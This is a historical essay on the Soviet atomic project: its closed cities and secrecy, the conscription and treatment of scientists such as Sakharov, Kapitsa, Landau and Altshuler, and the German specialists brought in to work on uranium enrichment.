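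Elsewhere, workers who quit illegally could often find another manager to hire them. That was almost impossible for someone who had no passport, lived inside a guarded fence, and was known by name to the security services.

### Did the closed cities copy the camps?

Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities inherited two features of Stalin's prison camps, physical isolation and language meant to hide what a place was. He uses "atomized urbanism" to mean that the state built real cities while trying to erase every public trace of them. The term also refers to the cities' shape, since a city inside a fence could not grow suburbs.

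His sources include a 1939 order on strict control of prisoners' letters and a 1943 instruction on the use of passes in the camps. In April 1948 the plutonium town in the Urals introduced a new way of addressing private and official mail. A month later, the ministry that ran the camps gave code names to a group of special camps.

Beria and his NKVD men had run the camps before the atomic project and would naturally have used the methods they knew, though similar practices do not prove copying. The link was even closer at Sarov, which had a large camp until 1953 whose inmates built the laboratories and the housing. When Sakharov first visited in 1949, he heard stories about its time as an ordinary prison camp. He described the place as a symbiosis between an ultra-modern research institute and a camp. Altshuler called the atomic towns the "white archipelago", which sounds like a reference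 to the Gulag archipelago.

There are other possible models, though. A guide that Siddiqi cites shows that Soviet defence factories had used numbers in place of names since the 1920s, and whoever hid the atomic towns could have copied the practice. The historian Kate Brown titled her 2011 article on the subject *The closed nuclear city and Big Brother: made in America*. Los Alamos also had fences, passes and censored mail, and Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about it. Any state that wanted to hide a weapons laboratory might also have arrived at similar rules on its own.

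Siddiqi's argument is therefore more convincing for the fence and the passes, which the security services ran in both kinds of place, than for the code names. Living conditions also limit the comparison. Camp prisoners were not given half a cottage to live in, and the camps used hunger to discipline them, whereas food was one of the privileges of working in Sarov.

### Who was watching, and who knew what

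Beria's authorised representatives could make trouble for anyone at a laboratory, and documents from KB-11 give some idea of how. In January 1953 Kurchatov and two senior officials of the First Chief Directorate wrote to Beria. About two weeks later V. I. Detnev, apparently the authorised representative at KB-11, sent Beria a separate memorandum. Beria could compare the scientists' reports with those of his representative.

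According to the museum's account, informers were everywhere below this level. In November 1947 an officer of the Ministry of State Security wrote a report on breaches of secrecy. In September 1948 the ministry reported the arrest of P. A. Lyubchenko, the head of capital construction at the site, for disclosing state secrets. He was a senior manager but not a physicist, and the project could replace him.

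Khariton and other leading scientists had bodyguards around the clock. The guards protected them from kidnapping or murder, and must also have made it hard for them to meet anyone unobserved.

The rules on paperwork affected more people. Because the authorities did not trust typists, scientists had to write all their reports by hand. They used code words for anything sensitive, such as "zero point" for a neutron. Gateway to Russia adds that staff in the atomic towns could not use the words "uranium" or "plutonium". This must have slowed the work, though it is hard to know by how much. Working without a colleague's results is harder than getting used to code words. When Sakharov visited in 1949, Zeldovich warned him that there were secrets everywhere and that he would be better off knowing as little as possible about what did not concern him. Zeldovich said that Khariton had taken on the burden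 of knowing it all.

The first Soviet bomb copied an American design, and this was kept secret even from most of the people working on it. Boris Altshuler writes that at KB-11 only Khariton, Zeldovich and probably Kirill Shchelkin, Khariton's deputy, knew about the intelligence material. The secrecy was especially frustrating for people who could see how to improve the design. Lev Altshuler, Zeldovich and two colleagues described a better bomb in the "Report of Four". (Boris Altshuler dates it to 1948, while the volume of his father's papers gives 1949.) The bomb based on the report was smaller than the copy of the American one and yielded about 40 kilotons instead of 22. Lev Altshuler kept asking Khariton why they were building the worse bomb, and never got an intelligible answer.

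The choice came from Beria's fear of what Stalin might do to him if the test failed, not from secrecy. KB-11 tested the better bomb in 1951. Secrecy did, however, prevent able people from understanding the decision or arguing against it. Most seem to have put up with this, perhaps because they believed in the purpose and had interesting experiments to do.

Copying the Americans did more harm with the hydrogen bomb. From 1946 Zeldovich led a small group in Moscow that tried to develop a design, nicknamed the "pipe", from information Klaus Fuchs had supplied. American physicists were working on the same idea and had found by 1950 that it was a dead end. Zeldovich's group also ran into serious difficulties, and the government decided to help.

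### How the project got Sakharov

By then Sakharov had turned down the weapons project twice, in 1946 and 1947. He was a young theorist at the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow, known as FIAN, and wanted to stay at the frontier of theoretical physics. There is no sign that anyone punished him for refusing. On 10 June 1948 a government decree set up groups at several institutes to support Zeldovich's work. Igor Tamm headed the FIAN group, which included Sakharov. Sakharov wrote that this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent".

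The new group expected little glory. Semyon Belenky, Tamm's deputy, said their task was to kiss Zeldovich's backside. Sakharov spent two months reading the reports of Zeldovich's group and catching up on gas dynamics and astrophysics, because a thermonuclear explosion has a lot in common with the interior of a star. He then proposed a completely different design, an atomic bomb surrounded by alternating layers of light thermonuclear fuel and heavy uranium. Vitaly Ginzburg, another member of the group, soon suggested a better fuel. The project tested this "layer cake" in August 1953, and it yielded 400 kilotons.

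The state had drafted Sakharov without asking him, and within about two months he had the most original idea in the Soviet weapons programme up to that point. He had it in Moscow, before he received the cottage and the large salary or lived behind a fence. He did need access to Zeldovich's secret reports, so the division of information cannot have been complete. He also needed superiors who would let his group pursue a different design from the one it had orders to support. This is a single case and Sakharov was an exceptional physicist, but it suggests that the project could get original work out of an unwilling recruit if the problem interested him.

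That autumn a state security general, apparently the authorised representative at FIAN, invited Sakharov to join the Communist Party. Sakharov refused, telling him that some of the party's past actions seemed wrong and that he condemned the arrests of innocent people and the brutal campaign against the better-off peasants. The sakharov.space history says that such words could have had serious consequences for anyone else. Sakharov had proposed the layer cake a month or two earlier, which probably helped.

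In early 1949 the project's leaders proposed that Sakharov move to KB-11. The offer came from Beria personally, and Sakharov, who had refused to join the party, did not think he could decline this time. He moved to Sarov in March 1950 to head a laboratory in the theoretical department. Tamm and Yuri Romanov, a younger member of the group, went too. In June 1953 the state gave Sakharov a doctorate for his secret results and excused him from defending a dissertation, which many of the project's other postgraduates were struggling to do.

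Ginzburg stayed behind because the authorities considered him politically unreliable. He writes in his memoir *Bygone days* that he was only too glad. With Tamm and Sakharov gone, he had little classified work and could follow his own interests. At the end of 1951 or the beginning of 1952, the security department cut off his access to his own notes on controlled fusion. The project thus lost much of the time of a future Nobel laureate who had improved its main design. Ginzburg got the life in Moscow that Sakharov had wanted when he refused the offers of 1946 and 1947. Yet the project sent Sakharov to its most secret laboratory even though he had told a general to his face what he thought of the party. These decisions follow no obvious consistent rule, though KB-11 may have felt it could manage without Ginzburg.

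### What the theorists talked about

Tamm arrived at Sarov in April 1950 with a rucksack on his back and skis in his hands. He, Sakharov and Romanov usually had breakfast and lunch together, and Tamm would tell the other two the news from the BBC, which he listened to regularly in English and Russian. Sakharov recalled that this was quite unusual at the time. Some of the news was political, and some was just interesting, such as the first ascent of Everest in 1953. In the evenings they played blindfold chess and the Chinese game of Go, and at weekends they went skiing or walking.

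A few theorists at the centre of the weapons programme discussed foreign broadcasts over breakfast in a town full of informers. Perhaps no one reported them, but it seems more likely that someone did and the security officers chose not to act. Tamm was in his fifties and highly regarded, and the work depended on his group. A young technician who repeated the BBC news in the canteen might not have been treated as leniently.

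This freedom was wider in politics than in the work itself. Sakharov could hear London's view of Soviet foreign policy, but he was not supposed to ask colleagues down the corridor what they were measuring. This restriction hampered the theorists less than experimenters like Altshuler, who depended more on what other groups were willing to tell them. The theorists could do much of their work with a blackboard and a few people who were allowed to talk to each other.

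### Sakharov's reasons

Sakharov later gave several explanations of why he worked so hard on something he had not chosen. In one, which Spiering quotes from his memoirs, he said he knew that the work was terrible and inhuman, but so was the war that had just ended. He had not been a soldier in that war, and he felt like a soldier in this new, scientific one. He came to ideas such as strategic balance and mutual deterrence only with time. When he wrote his memoirs, he still thought these ideas gave some intellectual justification for building thermonuclear weapons, though perhaps an incomplete one.

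He was harder on himself when he wrote about Stalin's death in March 1953. At the time he had written to his wife that he was thinking of the great man's humanity. He soon blushed to remember it, because he had known quite enough about the arrests, the torture and the deliberate starvation. He had felt committed to making the country strong enough to ensure peace, a goal he assumed he shared with Stalin. Because he had put so much of himself into that cause, he needed "to create an illusory world, to justify myself".

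In this second account, some of Sakharov's belief came after the work and because of it. People who supervise unwilling recruits might find that encouraging, since a person may come to believe in a project by working on it. It also makes his first explanation harder to take at face value, because feeling like a soldier could have been part of the same self-justification. He wrote all of this as a dissident, when he had some reason to describe his younger self as deluded, but the letter about Stalin is embarrassing enough that he is unlikely to have invented it.

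Sakharov certainly did more than he had to. Hargittai notes that he even proposed schemes for destroying densely populated foreign ports with thermonuclear devices. Nobody could have forced him to come up with that idea. He later said that if a thermonuclear war ever broke out, the judgement of his own role would change tragically, if he still had time to think about it. The scientists whom the journalist Vladimir Gubarev interviewed at Sarov in 1992 said they were proud and regretted nothing, but these were people who had stayed.

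### The threat to Lev Altshuler

Altshuler shared the project's aims but argued with the party. Sakharov recalled, in a passage reprinted in the 2011 volume of Altshuler's papers, that a commission came to KB-11 in 1950 to examine the senior scientific staff one at a time. It asked Sakharov what he thought of the chromosome theory of heredity. This was a test of loyalty, since the party had condemned genetics in 1948 in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's doctrines. Sakharov said that the theory was scientifically correct. The members of the commission exchanged glances, and nothing happened to him.

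Altshuler gave much the same answer and nearly lost his post for it. Sakharov and Yevgeny Zababakhin, one of the four who wrote the report on the better bomb, went to see Avraami Zavenyagin, an NKVD general and Vannikov's deputy, who was at the site. Zavenyagin called Altshuler's behaviour hooliganism. Because Altshuler was so useful, Zavenyagin agreed to take no action for the moment and to see how he behaved in future.

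In another well-known version, Khariton saved Altshuler by telephoning Beria. Beria asked only whether the laboratory really needed Altshuler, and when Khariton said it did, Beria let the matter drop.

The two versions probably describe different occasions. On 24 January 1952, Khariton sent Beria an assessment of Altshuler's work, since declassified, in connection with a proposal to remove Altshuler from KB-11. That was at least a year after the commission's visit, so Sakharov and Zababakhin cannot have settled the matter for good. The letter confirms that Khariton intervened with Beria himself, though it doesn't prove that he also telephoned. Someone had evidently kept the case open, which fits Zavenyagin's promise to wait and see. People who told the story later may have combined the two rescues, or remembered the one that involved them or their friends.

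In both versions, Altshuler's defenders argued that he was useful, without trying to persuade a general that genetics was sound or that a man who defended it could be loyal. This kept Altshuler at KB-11 but did not clear his name, and he would have been in danger again as soon as the laboratory could do without him. He worked there until 1969.

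## Kapitsa and Landau: a refusal and a reluctant participant

Altshuler wanted to stay on the project, but two better-known physicists, both future Nobel laureates, did not. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on the Special Committee, asked Stalin in the autumn of 1945 to release him from it, and lost his institute the following year. Lev Landau, who headed the theory group at that institute, thought an open refusal too dangerous. He did the calculations he was assigned while Stalin was alive, and later left the project.

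### Kapitsa before the bomb

The Soviet state had already made Kapitsa work for it against his will once. He went to Cambridge in 1921, made his name there under Ernest Rutherford, and from 1926 visited home almost every year. In the autumn of 1934, officials told him that he could not go back to England. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, traces what happened next through Kapitsa's letters. For two years he did almost no physics because his instruments were in Cambridge. He considered joining Ivan Pavlov in physiology, but officials objected. The government built him the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow and bought copies of his main equipment from Cambridge. When the building work ran late, he told a deputy head of government that the state was like someone who had stolen a neighbour's violin, could not play it, and was using it to knock in nails.

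Kapitsa resumed research in the autumn of 1936 and within about a year had discovered superfluidity, the ability of very cold liquid helium to flow without friction. The state benefited from detaining him only after it gave him his own laboratory, scarce foreign supplies, and more freedom to hire and spend than other institute directors had.

Kapitsa also got used to speaking his mind. Forty-five of his letters to Stalin survive, and in 1935 he warned Molotov that nobody would train him like a dog. Kozhevnikov thinks that officials tolerated this partly because they saw him as almost a foreigner after his thirteen years abroad, and that Kapitsa may have taken advantage of this.

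By 1945 Kapitsa was also a senior official. He had invented a turbine for liquefying air, from which industry extracts oxygen, and had fought for years with factories that did not want to build it. In 1943 the government put him in charge of a new oxygen administration, Glavkislorod, so that he could give the orders himself. Its plant near Moscow soon produced about a sixth of the country's liquid oxygen. In April 1945 he became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour. When he joined the Special Committee four months later, he had already been put in command as a scientist and had succeeded.

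### The letters of October and November 1945

Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria began over oxygen. The head of a rival administration, M. K. Sukov, wrote to Stalin in August 1945 that Kapitsa behaved like a monopolist and cared more about his own inventions than about production. Beria read out parts of the letter at a government meeting and proposed making Sukov Kapitsa's deputy. Kapitsa appealed to Malenkov, who would not intervene, and on 3 October Kapitsa wrote to Stalin.

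Kapitsa complained that Beria was rude. He also wrote that the state would sooner or later have to give scientists the rank that patriarchs had once held beside emperors. Otherwise, he argued, scientists would not always serve with enthusiasm, and the Soviet Union, unlike capitalist America, could not buy them. The salaries at Sarov suggest that the government soon tried to do so. Kapitsa asked Stalin to relieve him of both the oxygen administration and the bomb.

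Stalin did not reply. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, this time entirely about the bomb. He wanted a two-year plan for building the plants, with research continuing alongside, and a single line of attack under one commander advised by a small council. He wrote that the project should choose its leaders by what they had accomplished, not by what they promised. Kozhevnikov reads this as a dig at Kurchatov, whom physicists had not considered one of their best. Kapitsa complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but was weak at understanding the score, and proposed that no administrator's order be valid until a scientist had signed it. He felt responsible for the whole project, he wrote, "and yet I have no power to do things my way". He asked very insistently to be released.

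Kapitsa also opposed copying the American bomb. As Артёмов points out, the project's leaders saw copying as a first step, after which Soviet designers would improve on what they had borrowed. Kapitsa told Stalin that the project should look for quicker and cheaper ways to make a bomb. Kurchatov instead worked on graphite and heavy-water reactors at the same time, and on every feasible way of separating uranium isotopes, sometimes giving two groups the same problem. This wasted scarce people and materials, as Kapitsa objected, but it also meant that one failure would not stop the project.

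Nobody knows whether Kapitsa's way would have worked, but the decision to copy made him much easier to do without. His great strength was finding an original solution and forcing industry to build it, and the leadership had just decided against one. His own research was on magnetism and low temperatures, and Kurchatov already had the nuclear physicists. In December 1945 Stalin released him from the committee and its technical council, but he kept the oxygen administration and his institute.

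### The loss of the institute

After a meeting with Stalin, Molotov and Beria in January 1946, Kurchatov noted that someone had asked how useful Kapitsa's work was, and that someone had also questioned whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the motherland. One of the three was Abram Ioffe, who had taught most of the project's scientists, so a physicist could come under suspicion without having quarrelled with Beria.

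In March 1946 a reorganisation of the leadership put Glavkislorod under Beria's supervision. On 4 April Stalin sent Kapitsa a friendly note saying he had received all of Kapitsa's letters, there was much to learn from them, and he was thinking of meeting him. Kapitsa's former assistant Pavel Rubinin believed that the prospect of this meeting made Beria act. Kozhevnikov found no document proving this, but he thinks the circumstances make Beria's involvement likely.

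The attack took the form of a technical review. A state commission examined Kapitsa's newest oxygen machine in April and reported only slight defects. The government then told it to review all of Glavkislorod's work and added new members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as his scientific opponents. In June the enlarged commission, which had not invited Kapitsa to its meetings, concluded that German machines were more economical. One member, the metallurgist Ivan Bardin, wrote a dissenting opinion, to no effect. On 17 August 1946 Stalin signed a decree that removed Kapitsa from the oxygen administration and from his own institute. Sukov took over the administration, and Anatoly Aleksandrov, another of Ioffe's students, took over the institute.

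One of the charges in the oxygen decree was that Kapitsa had deliberately ignored foreign innovations. He had taken the same attitude to the bomb.

Accounts differ on what happened to him next. According to Nuremberg.media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021), the authorities put him under house arrest, and he owed its mild conditions to Stalin. Kozhevnikov describes a less formal arrangement, in which Kapitsa moved to his country house because his Moscow home stood on the institute's grounds. He held a chair at Moscow University until May 1947 and another from that September until January 1950, which is hard to reconcile with literal house arrest, even if he taught very little. Officials took away the second chair, saying he had too few teaching duties, but other documents suggest that his real offence was missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday.

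He was still badly isolated. He built a small laboratory at the country house, where he worked on theory, did experiments that needed no elaborate equipment, and published several papers. Some people helped quietly. Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, issued the report that the Academy based Kapitsa's dismissal on, but a year later he privately asked another institute to hire him. Kapitsa wrote to Malenkov within weeks of Beria's arrest in 1953, and in August the Academy gave his home laboratory official status. He became director of his old institute again in 1955. His son told PBS that the affair had lasted seven years.

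### Did Kapitsa object to the bomb itself?

Outside the Soviet Union, people came to believe that Kapitsa had refused to make nuclear weapons. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated an account, brought back by American scientists from a visit, that he fell from favour because he would not work on such weapons and insisted that a scientist must judge the direction of his own research. The report is unreliable on other points, since it calls Kapitsa, a low-temperature physicist, the country's leading nuclear physicist. Even in this account, he objected to taking orders about his research, and his objection had little to do with the destruction a bomb causes.

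Kapitsa's letters of 1945 contain no moral objection to the bomb, but that doesn't show he had none, since it would have been foolish to write one to Stalin. He also gave detailed advice on getting the bomb sooner and more cheaply, and asked for scientists to have a veto over how it was built, which is better evidence that he didn't object on moral grounds. Kozhevnikov suspects that the offers to resign were partly rhetoric, and that Kapitsa was really telling Stalin he could run the project better himself.

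Kapitsa had no general objection to military work either. During the war his oxygen had gone to the air force and to explosives factories, and between 1948 and 1950 he wrote to Stalin and Malenkov about the military significance of his new research. By then he badly wanted to recover his position, so these letters may not reflect what he would have chosen freely. He may also have had doubts he never wrote down. But everything he is known to have done in those years is consistent with a willingness to build the bomb if he were in charge of it, though not under Beria.

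That also helps to explain the penalty. Sakharov's two early refusals seem to have gone unpunished, but he was young and little known and, unlike Kapitsa, had not told Stalin in writing that Beria was incompetent. Kapitsa lost nothing immediately when he left the bomb project in December 1945. The penalty came eight months later, through a dispute that had made him powerful enemies before the Special Committee existed.

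### Landau's arrest and Kapitsa's pledge

Kapitsa had used his letters to help others as well. In the spring of 1938 the NKVD arrested Landau, then thirty and the institute's leading theorist. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin at once and got no answer. On 6 April 1939 he wrote to Molotov, and on 26 April to Beria, who had recently taken over the NKVD. Landau was back at the institute two days later. As in all his appeals for arrested colleagues, Kapitsa argued that the man's work was valuable and did not question whether the arrest was just. Altshuler's friends at Sarov later used the same method.

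The order for Landau's release, translated in *The discovery of superfluidity*, stated that the investigators had "convincingly exposed" him as a member of an anti-Soviet group, guilty of sabotage and of trying to distribute an anti-Soviet leaflet. It nevertheless ordered his release because he was a major specialist in theoretical physics who might be useful to Soviet science, and because Kapitsa had vouched for him. The NKVD released him "in the trust of Academician Kapitza" and sent the case files to the archive.

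One very good result of the bargain was that Landau went on to explain the superfluidity Kapitsa had discovered, for which he won the Nobel Prize. But the case against Landau still existed, and after August 1946 Kapitsa, who had vouched for him, was in disgrace. There is no sign that anyone threatened Landau with the old file to get him to work on the project, but after a year in prison he would hardly have needed reminding of it.

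### What he calculated

*L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study of the First Chief Directorate's archives, credits Landau with two kinds of important work. The first was the theory of heterogeneous reactors, in which the uranium sits in separate rods or lumps inside a material such as graphite. Neutrons released in one piece of uranium slow down in the graphite before they reach the next, so fewer are lost at intermediate speeds, where the common isotope of uranium easily absorbs them without splitting. Designers use the theory to work out how thick to make the pieces and how far apart to put them, and therefore whether a given stock of uranium and graphite will sustain a chain reaction. The Soviet plutonium reactors were heterogeneous.

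The second was calculation for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. A bomb's core starts to blow itself apart as soon as it releases energy, and the chain reaction stops once the core has expanded far enough. To predict the yield, theorists have to calculate the growth in neutrons and the expansion of the material together, over much less than a millionth of a second. Sakharov's layer cake was harder still, because heat and neutrons passed between moving layers of different materials. No formula solves these problems, so someone has to work through them in small steps, using a method that keeps small errors from growing large enough to ruin the result.

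This work was valuable and required great skill, but another person could specify it in advance. Zeldovich or Sakharov could propose a design, and Landau could be asked what it would do.

### The evidence of the security file

Landau wrote few letters and kept almost none, so the fullest record of his views comes from the people who spied on him. In December 1957 the KGB sent a long report on him to Vladimir Kirillin, head of the Communist Party's science department. The report is available in English as the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017).

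KGB agents had been reporting on Landau's conversations since at least 1947, when he told someone that Soviet scientists had prostituted science. In 1952 he had what the report calls very important work for the nuclear industry, but he was determined to do as little of it as possible. He said a reasonable person should use all his strength to keep out of the heart of nuclear affairs, but should be very careful about how he refused. In January 1953 he told a close friend that he would do only pure science if it were not for "Clause 5", the line in Soviet documents that gave a person's ethnicity. Landau was Jewish. He said secret work gave him some influence, but he was falling behind in real physics. He said he did not care whether Soviet physics ranked first or tenth, because the state had reduced him to "an educated slave".

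There are good reasons to be careful with this material. The report is a summary by officers who considered Landau hostile to "the entire Soviet reality" and chose their quotations to prove it. Informers had a motive to report damaging remarks. Hidden microphones picked up some of the conversations from 1956 and 1957, but for the years when Landau was working on the bombs, the KGB cites agents, who were presumably writing from memory. The officers also got the year of his arrest wrong, although the security services had the case file. The archive warns that nobody has verified the translation and that its editor rewrote the English in places.

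Landau may also have suspected that some of his listeners were informers. In the summer of 1953 he made remarks about the fall of Beria that one agent considered slanderous, and later he told a different agent that he had been wrong. From October on, agents heard him praise government policy, though he could also have changed his mind by then.

Even so, the general picture is believable. Several agents reported much the same attitude over several years, and it agrees with MacTutor's biography *Lev Davidovich Landau*, which describes a young man who believed staunchly in communist principles but later came to hate the Soviet leadership. The remark about Clause 5 also fits its date. Two months earlier Stalin had ordered the arrest of the leading Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish, and anti-Semitism was worsening across the country. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet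 bomb in The New York Review of Books, the authorities spared Jewish physicists because the project needed them. Landau joked that this was the first time the atomic bomb had proved a defensive weapon.

The KGB reported that experts thought Landau capable of new discoveries, but that his work consisted mainly of specific tasks, which he performed "in good faith". The officers were collecting everything they could against him, so they had no reason to invent the remark about good faith, and they did not accuse him of bad work. The archives of the First Chief Directorate also show that his contribution was important.

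So the state got competent answers from Landau, but it is harder to establish whether it got anything more. His work on reactor theory took original thought, even if someone else had set the problem. Still, neither source credits him with proposing a weapon or asking for more to do, and he reportedly said that he was trying to avoid that. He may have had no ideas for bombs, but a drafted theorist could do more than he was asked if he wanted to, as Sakharov had with the layer cake.

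The security services apparently knew in 1952 that Landau, their best theorist, meant to do as little as he could, but there is no record that they acted on it. They had no remedy, because although they could have checked whether his calculations were finished and correct, nobody could tell whether he was keeping ideas to himself.

### How he got out

Stalin died in March 1953, the doctors were soon free, and Beria was under arrest by July. The danger that Landau had given as his reason for doing secret work was now much smaller. By the spring of 1955 he was telling people that he would never agree to do it again.

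The project tried to get him back in late March 1955, when Avraami Zavenyagin, by then the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, called in Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg to discuss secret work. Landau was angry with Zeldovich, whom he seems to have blamed for the invitation, and on the way to the ministry he warned Ginzburg not to ask for him. Zavenyagin received him politely, and Landau quickly persuaded the meeting that he should not take part. He felt unable to refuse an offer to talk about the problems now and then, but he told a friend afterwards that there would be no talks. This account survives because the friend was a KGB agent.

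Fear was only one of Landau's reasons for working, and he had other reasons to stop besides no longer being afraid. He wanted to return to pure science, and the KGB thought he also hoped to travel abroad, which was harder for anyone who did secret work. In the remarks in the report, he objected to the state that ordered nuclear weapons but made no moral argument against the weapons themselves. He said that an intelligent man who wanted a happy life should keep away from the state's tasks.

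### What fame and patrons were worth

Kapitsa's reputation abroad and his access to Stalin let him write things that would probably have sent another man to a camp. But his reputation and access did not protect his job once Beria and the commission had turned against him, because both Glavkislorod and the bomb project could run without him. His patrons could do only small favours for him. Kozhevnikov thinks Malenkov was probably sympathetic, but Kapitsa recovered his position only after Beria, his main enemy, fell from power.

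Landau had one patron who mattered, and lost him in 1946. After that he had to rely on his usefulness for protection, so he had a reason to do the assigned work properly even though he despised it. He feared that a clumsy refusal would be dangerous, which was reasonable given the 1939 release order. When he finally refused, after Stalin had died and he had become more famous, the minister was friendly.

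Landau hoped to be allowed to travel abroad as a reward, but in these years he never was. In May 1957 he gave the American physicist Victor Weisskopf a list of Soviet scientists to invite to the United States that included himself. According to the KGB, he also told Weisskopf that Igor Tamm had worked on the calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and that he had done so too, to a lesser extent. He had reason to play down his part to an American. The KGB treated the conversation as a breach of security. One of the people closest to Landau had advised against letting him travel, because there was no guarantee he would come back.

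## German specialists and imprisoned scientists

The Soviet security services recruited about 400 scientists and technicians, mostly German and some Austrian, for atomic work, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). Soviet officials brought them to the country in 1945 and 1946 and housed them under guard, apart from the main Soviet laboratories. Those at Sungul in the Urals worked beside Soviet convicts.

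### Search teams in Germany

On 23 March 1945 Beria proposed to Stalin that special teams search Germany for atomic technology and the people who created it. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, cites an estimate that nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went. Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 employees at the time, so research in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months. Avraami Zavenyagin, the NKVD general who later dealt with Altshuler and Landau, led the operation. Khariton and several other physicists travelled in NKVD colonels' uniforms.

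The teams also took equipment. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025) mentions an order from Beria, dated 15 May, less than a week after the surrender, to move German apparatus to a Soviet laboratory.

Their most valuable find was uranium. Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, who later ran the Soviet enrichment programme, traced a large shipment to a company manager who refused to tell them where it was. They handed him to military counter-intelligence, and by the next morning he had named a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the two physicists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a tannery in the tenth. Altogether the teams sent home about 300 tonnes of uranium compounds. In May 1945 Laboratory No. 2 had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide. Khariton said that Kurchatov thought the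 find had saved the project a year.

### Volunteers, captives and people in between

Official Soviet histories claimed that all the Germans came willingly and under contract. Some did want to come. Three agreed in 1944 to go to the Soviet Union after the war: Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who headed a research laboratory at Siemens; Peter Adolf Thiessen, a physical chemist; and Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with his own laboratory in Berlin. Hertz apparently felt he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity.

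Von Ardenne and Thiessen expected to stay in the Soviet Union only long enough to set up new institutes. On 21 May 1945 von Ardenne flew to Moscow, thinking he would sign an agreement. An interpreter at the airfield asked him, "Haven't you brought your children with you?" Ten minutes after he had left for the airport in Berlin, nearly 100 soldiers had arrived at his laboratory and ordered everyone to pack. They filled about 750 boxes, and his children and staff reached Moscow by train three weeks later.

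Nikolaus Riehl had less choice. He was chief scientist of the Auer company, which made Germany's uranium metal, and he had moved west of Berlin hoping that the British or Americans would get there before the Soviets. Two Soviet physicists dressed as colonels asked him to join them in Berlin for a few days of discussions. He later wrote that the few days lasted ten years. Oleynikov thinks Riehl could probably have refused, but Riehl must have known that soldiers might then come to arrest him.

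Many lesser-known specialists signed up because they were hungry. Recruiters told them the work would last a year or two. Food parcels for relatives in Germany mattered a great deal to the groups in Russia.

Other Germans had no choice about going. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an account of how Western intelligence tracked the Germans, describes the scientist Adolf Krebs, whom the Russians flew to Moscow without his consent for what amounted to a job interview. They let him return to East Germany, and he defected in early 1947. At 4.15 a.m. on 21 October 1946, soldiers surrounded the homes of specialists across the Soviet zone, told them to pack and put them on trains. Most of these specialists worked on rockets, but one group went to Moscow to work on heavy water, which some reactors need.

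The Soviet authorities also searched their prisoner-of-war camps for anyone with useful training. They collected prisoners with scientific degrees in a camp at Krasnogorsk, near Moscow, where they found Gernot Zippe, a physicist from Vienna. Max Steenbeck, a Siemens director who had led a militia unit at his factory, was in a camp in Poznań when he wrote to the NKVD about his scientific background. By November 1945 he was at a country house outside Moscow, where the authorities were feeding him cream to get him fit again.

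Contracts did little to protect the Germans who signed them. Heinz Pose, a reactor physicist, spent six months of 1946 in Germany hiring staff on two-year contracts for a laboratory at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. In 1948 the authorities fenced in the site, which had been open, and let the Germans out only with escorts. The two-year contracts had expired by then, but nobody had gone home. Two of Pose's scientists, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, declared a strike, apparently hoping that the security services would find no other use for them and send them back. The authorities instead imprisoned both as ringleaders of sabotage. Riewe was sentenced to 25 years in the camps and essentially disappeared.

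### Isotope separation on the Black Sea

Soon after Hiroshima, Beria called in the leaders of the German groups one at a time. He told von Ardenne to build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne realised that if he did, he would never see Germany again, so he suggested that his institute enrich uranium and leave the bomb to the Russians. After half an hour's discussion, the officials agreed. They lost little by agreeing, since they already had the American design and good reason to keep foreigners away from it.

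Von Ardenne and Hertz each got an institute in a former resort building near Sukhumi, on the Georgian coast. Von Ardenne remembered choosing Georgia over the Crimea and the Moscow region, although a Soviet account mentions only a decision to send him to Georgia. He started with about 20 co-workers, and by the late 1940s nearly 300 Germans worked under him, many of them prisoners of war.

The place was warm, and families lived there together, but guards accompanied anyone who left the compound. Censors read all the letters, which carried only a Moscow post-box number. Domestic news got through, and Lowenhaupt describes how British and American analysts used it to work out who lived near whom. Several people wrote about a small child who had died playing with matches. Others mentioned scarlet fever, or reported that the Bernhardts had visited the Schrottkes on Saturday and the Schrottkes had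 returned the visit on Sunday.

Hertz could bargain a little. When the apparatus from his Berlin laboratory went to an institute in Kharkov, he warned that with the equipment of 1900 he would do the physics of 1900, and his supplies soon improved.

The institutes' most useful work was on gaseous diffusion. In this process, pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas through a barrier full of microscopic pores. Molecules containing the lighter, fissile isotope move slightly faster, so a little more of it gets through. One pass raises its proportion by at most about 0.4 per cent, so a plant needs thousands of stages. The pores have to be no wider than the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, which shrinks as the pressure rises. Finer pores therefore allow higher pressure, so the same machine can process more gas.

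The first Soviet barriers were flat nickel plates. They worked at 20 to 30 millimetres of mercury, and about a tenth of their pores were too large to separate anything. In 1947 two German groups began designing tubes. Thiessen's group sprayed nickel powder onto a very fine nickel mesh, baked it, and rolled and welded it into a tube. Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist in Hertz's institute, mixed nickel into a paste that he could squeeze out as a seamless tube. Both designs worked at up to 50 millimetres, and Oleynikov calculates that they could raise a plant's capacity by a factor of 2 to 2.5 if the compressors could cope. The project used the tubes in its second generation of machines.

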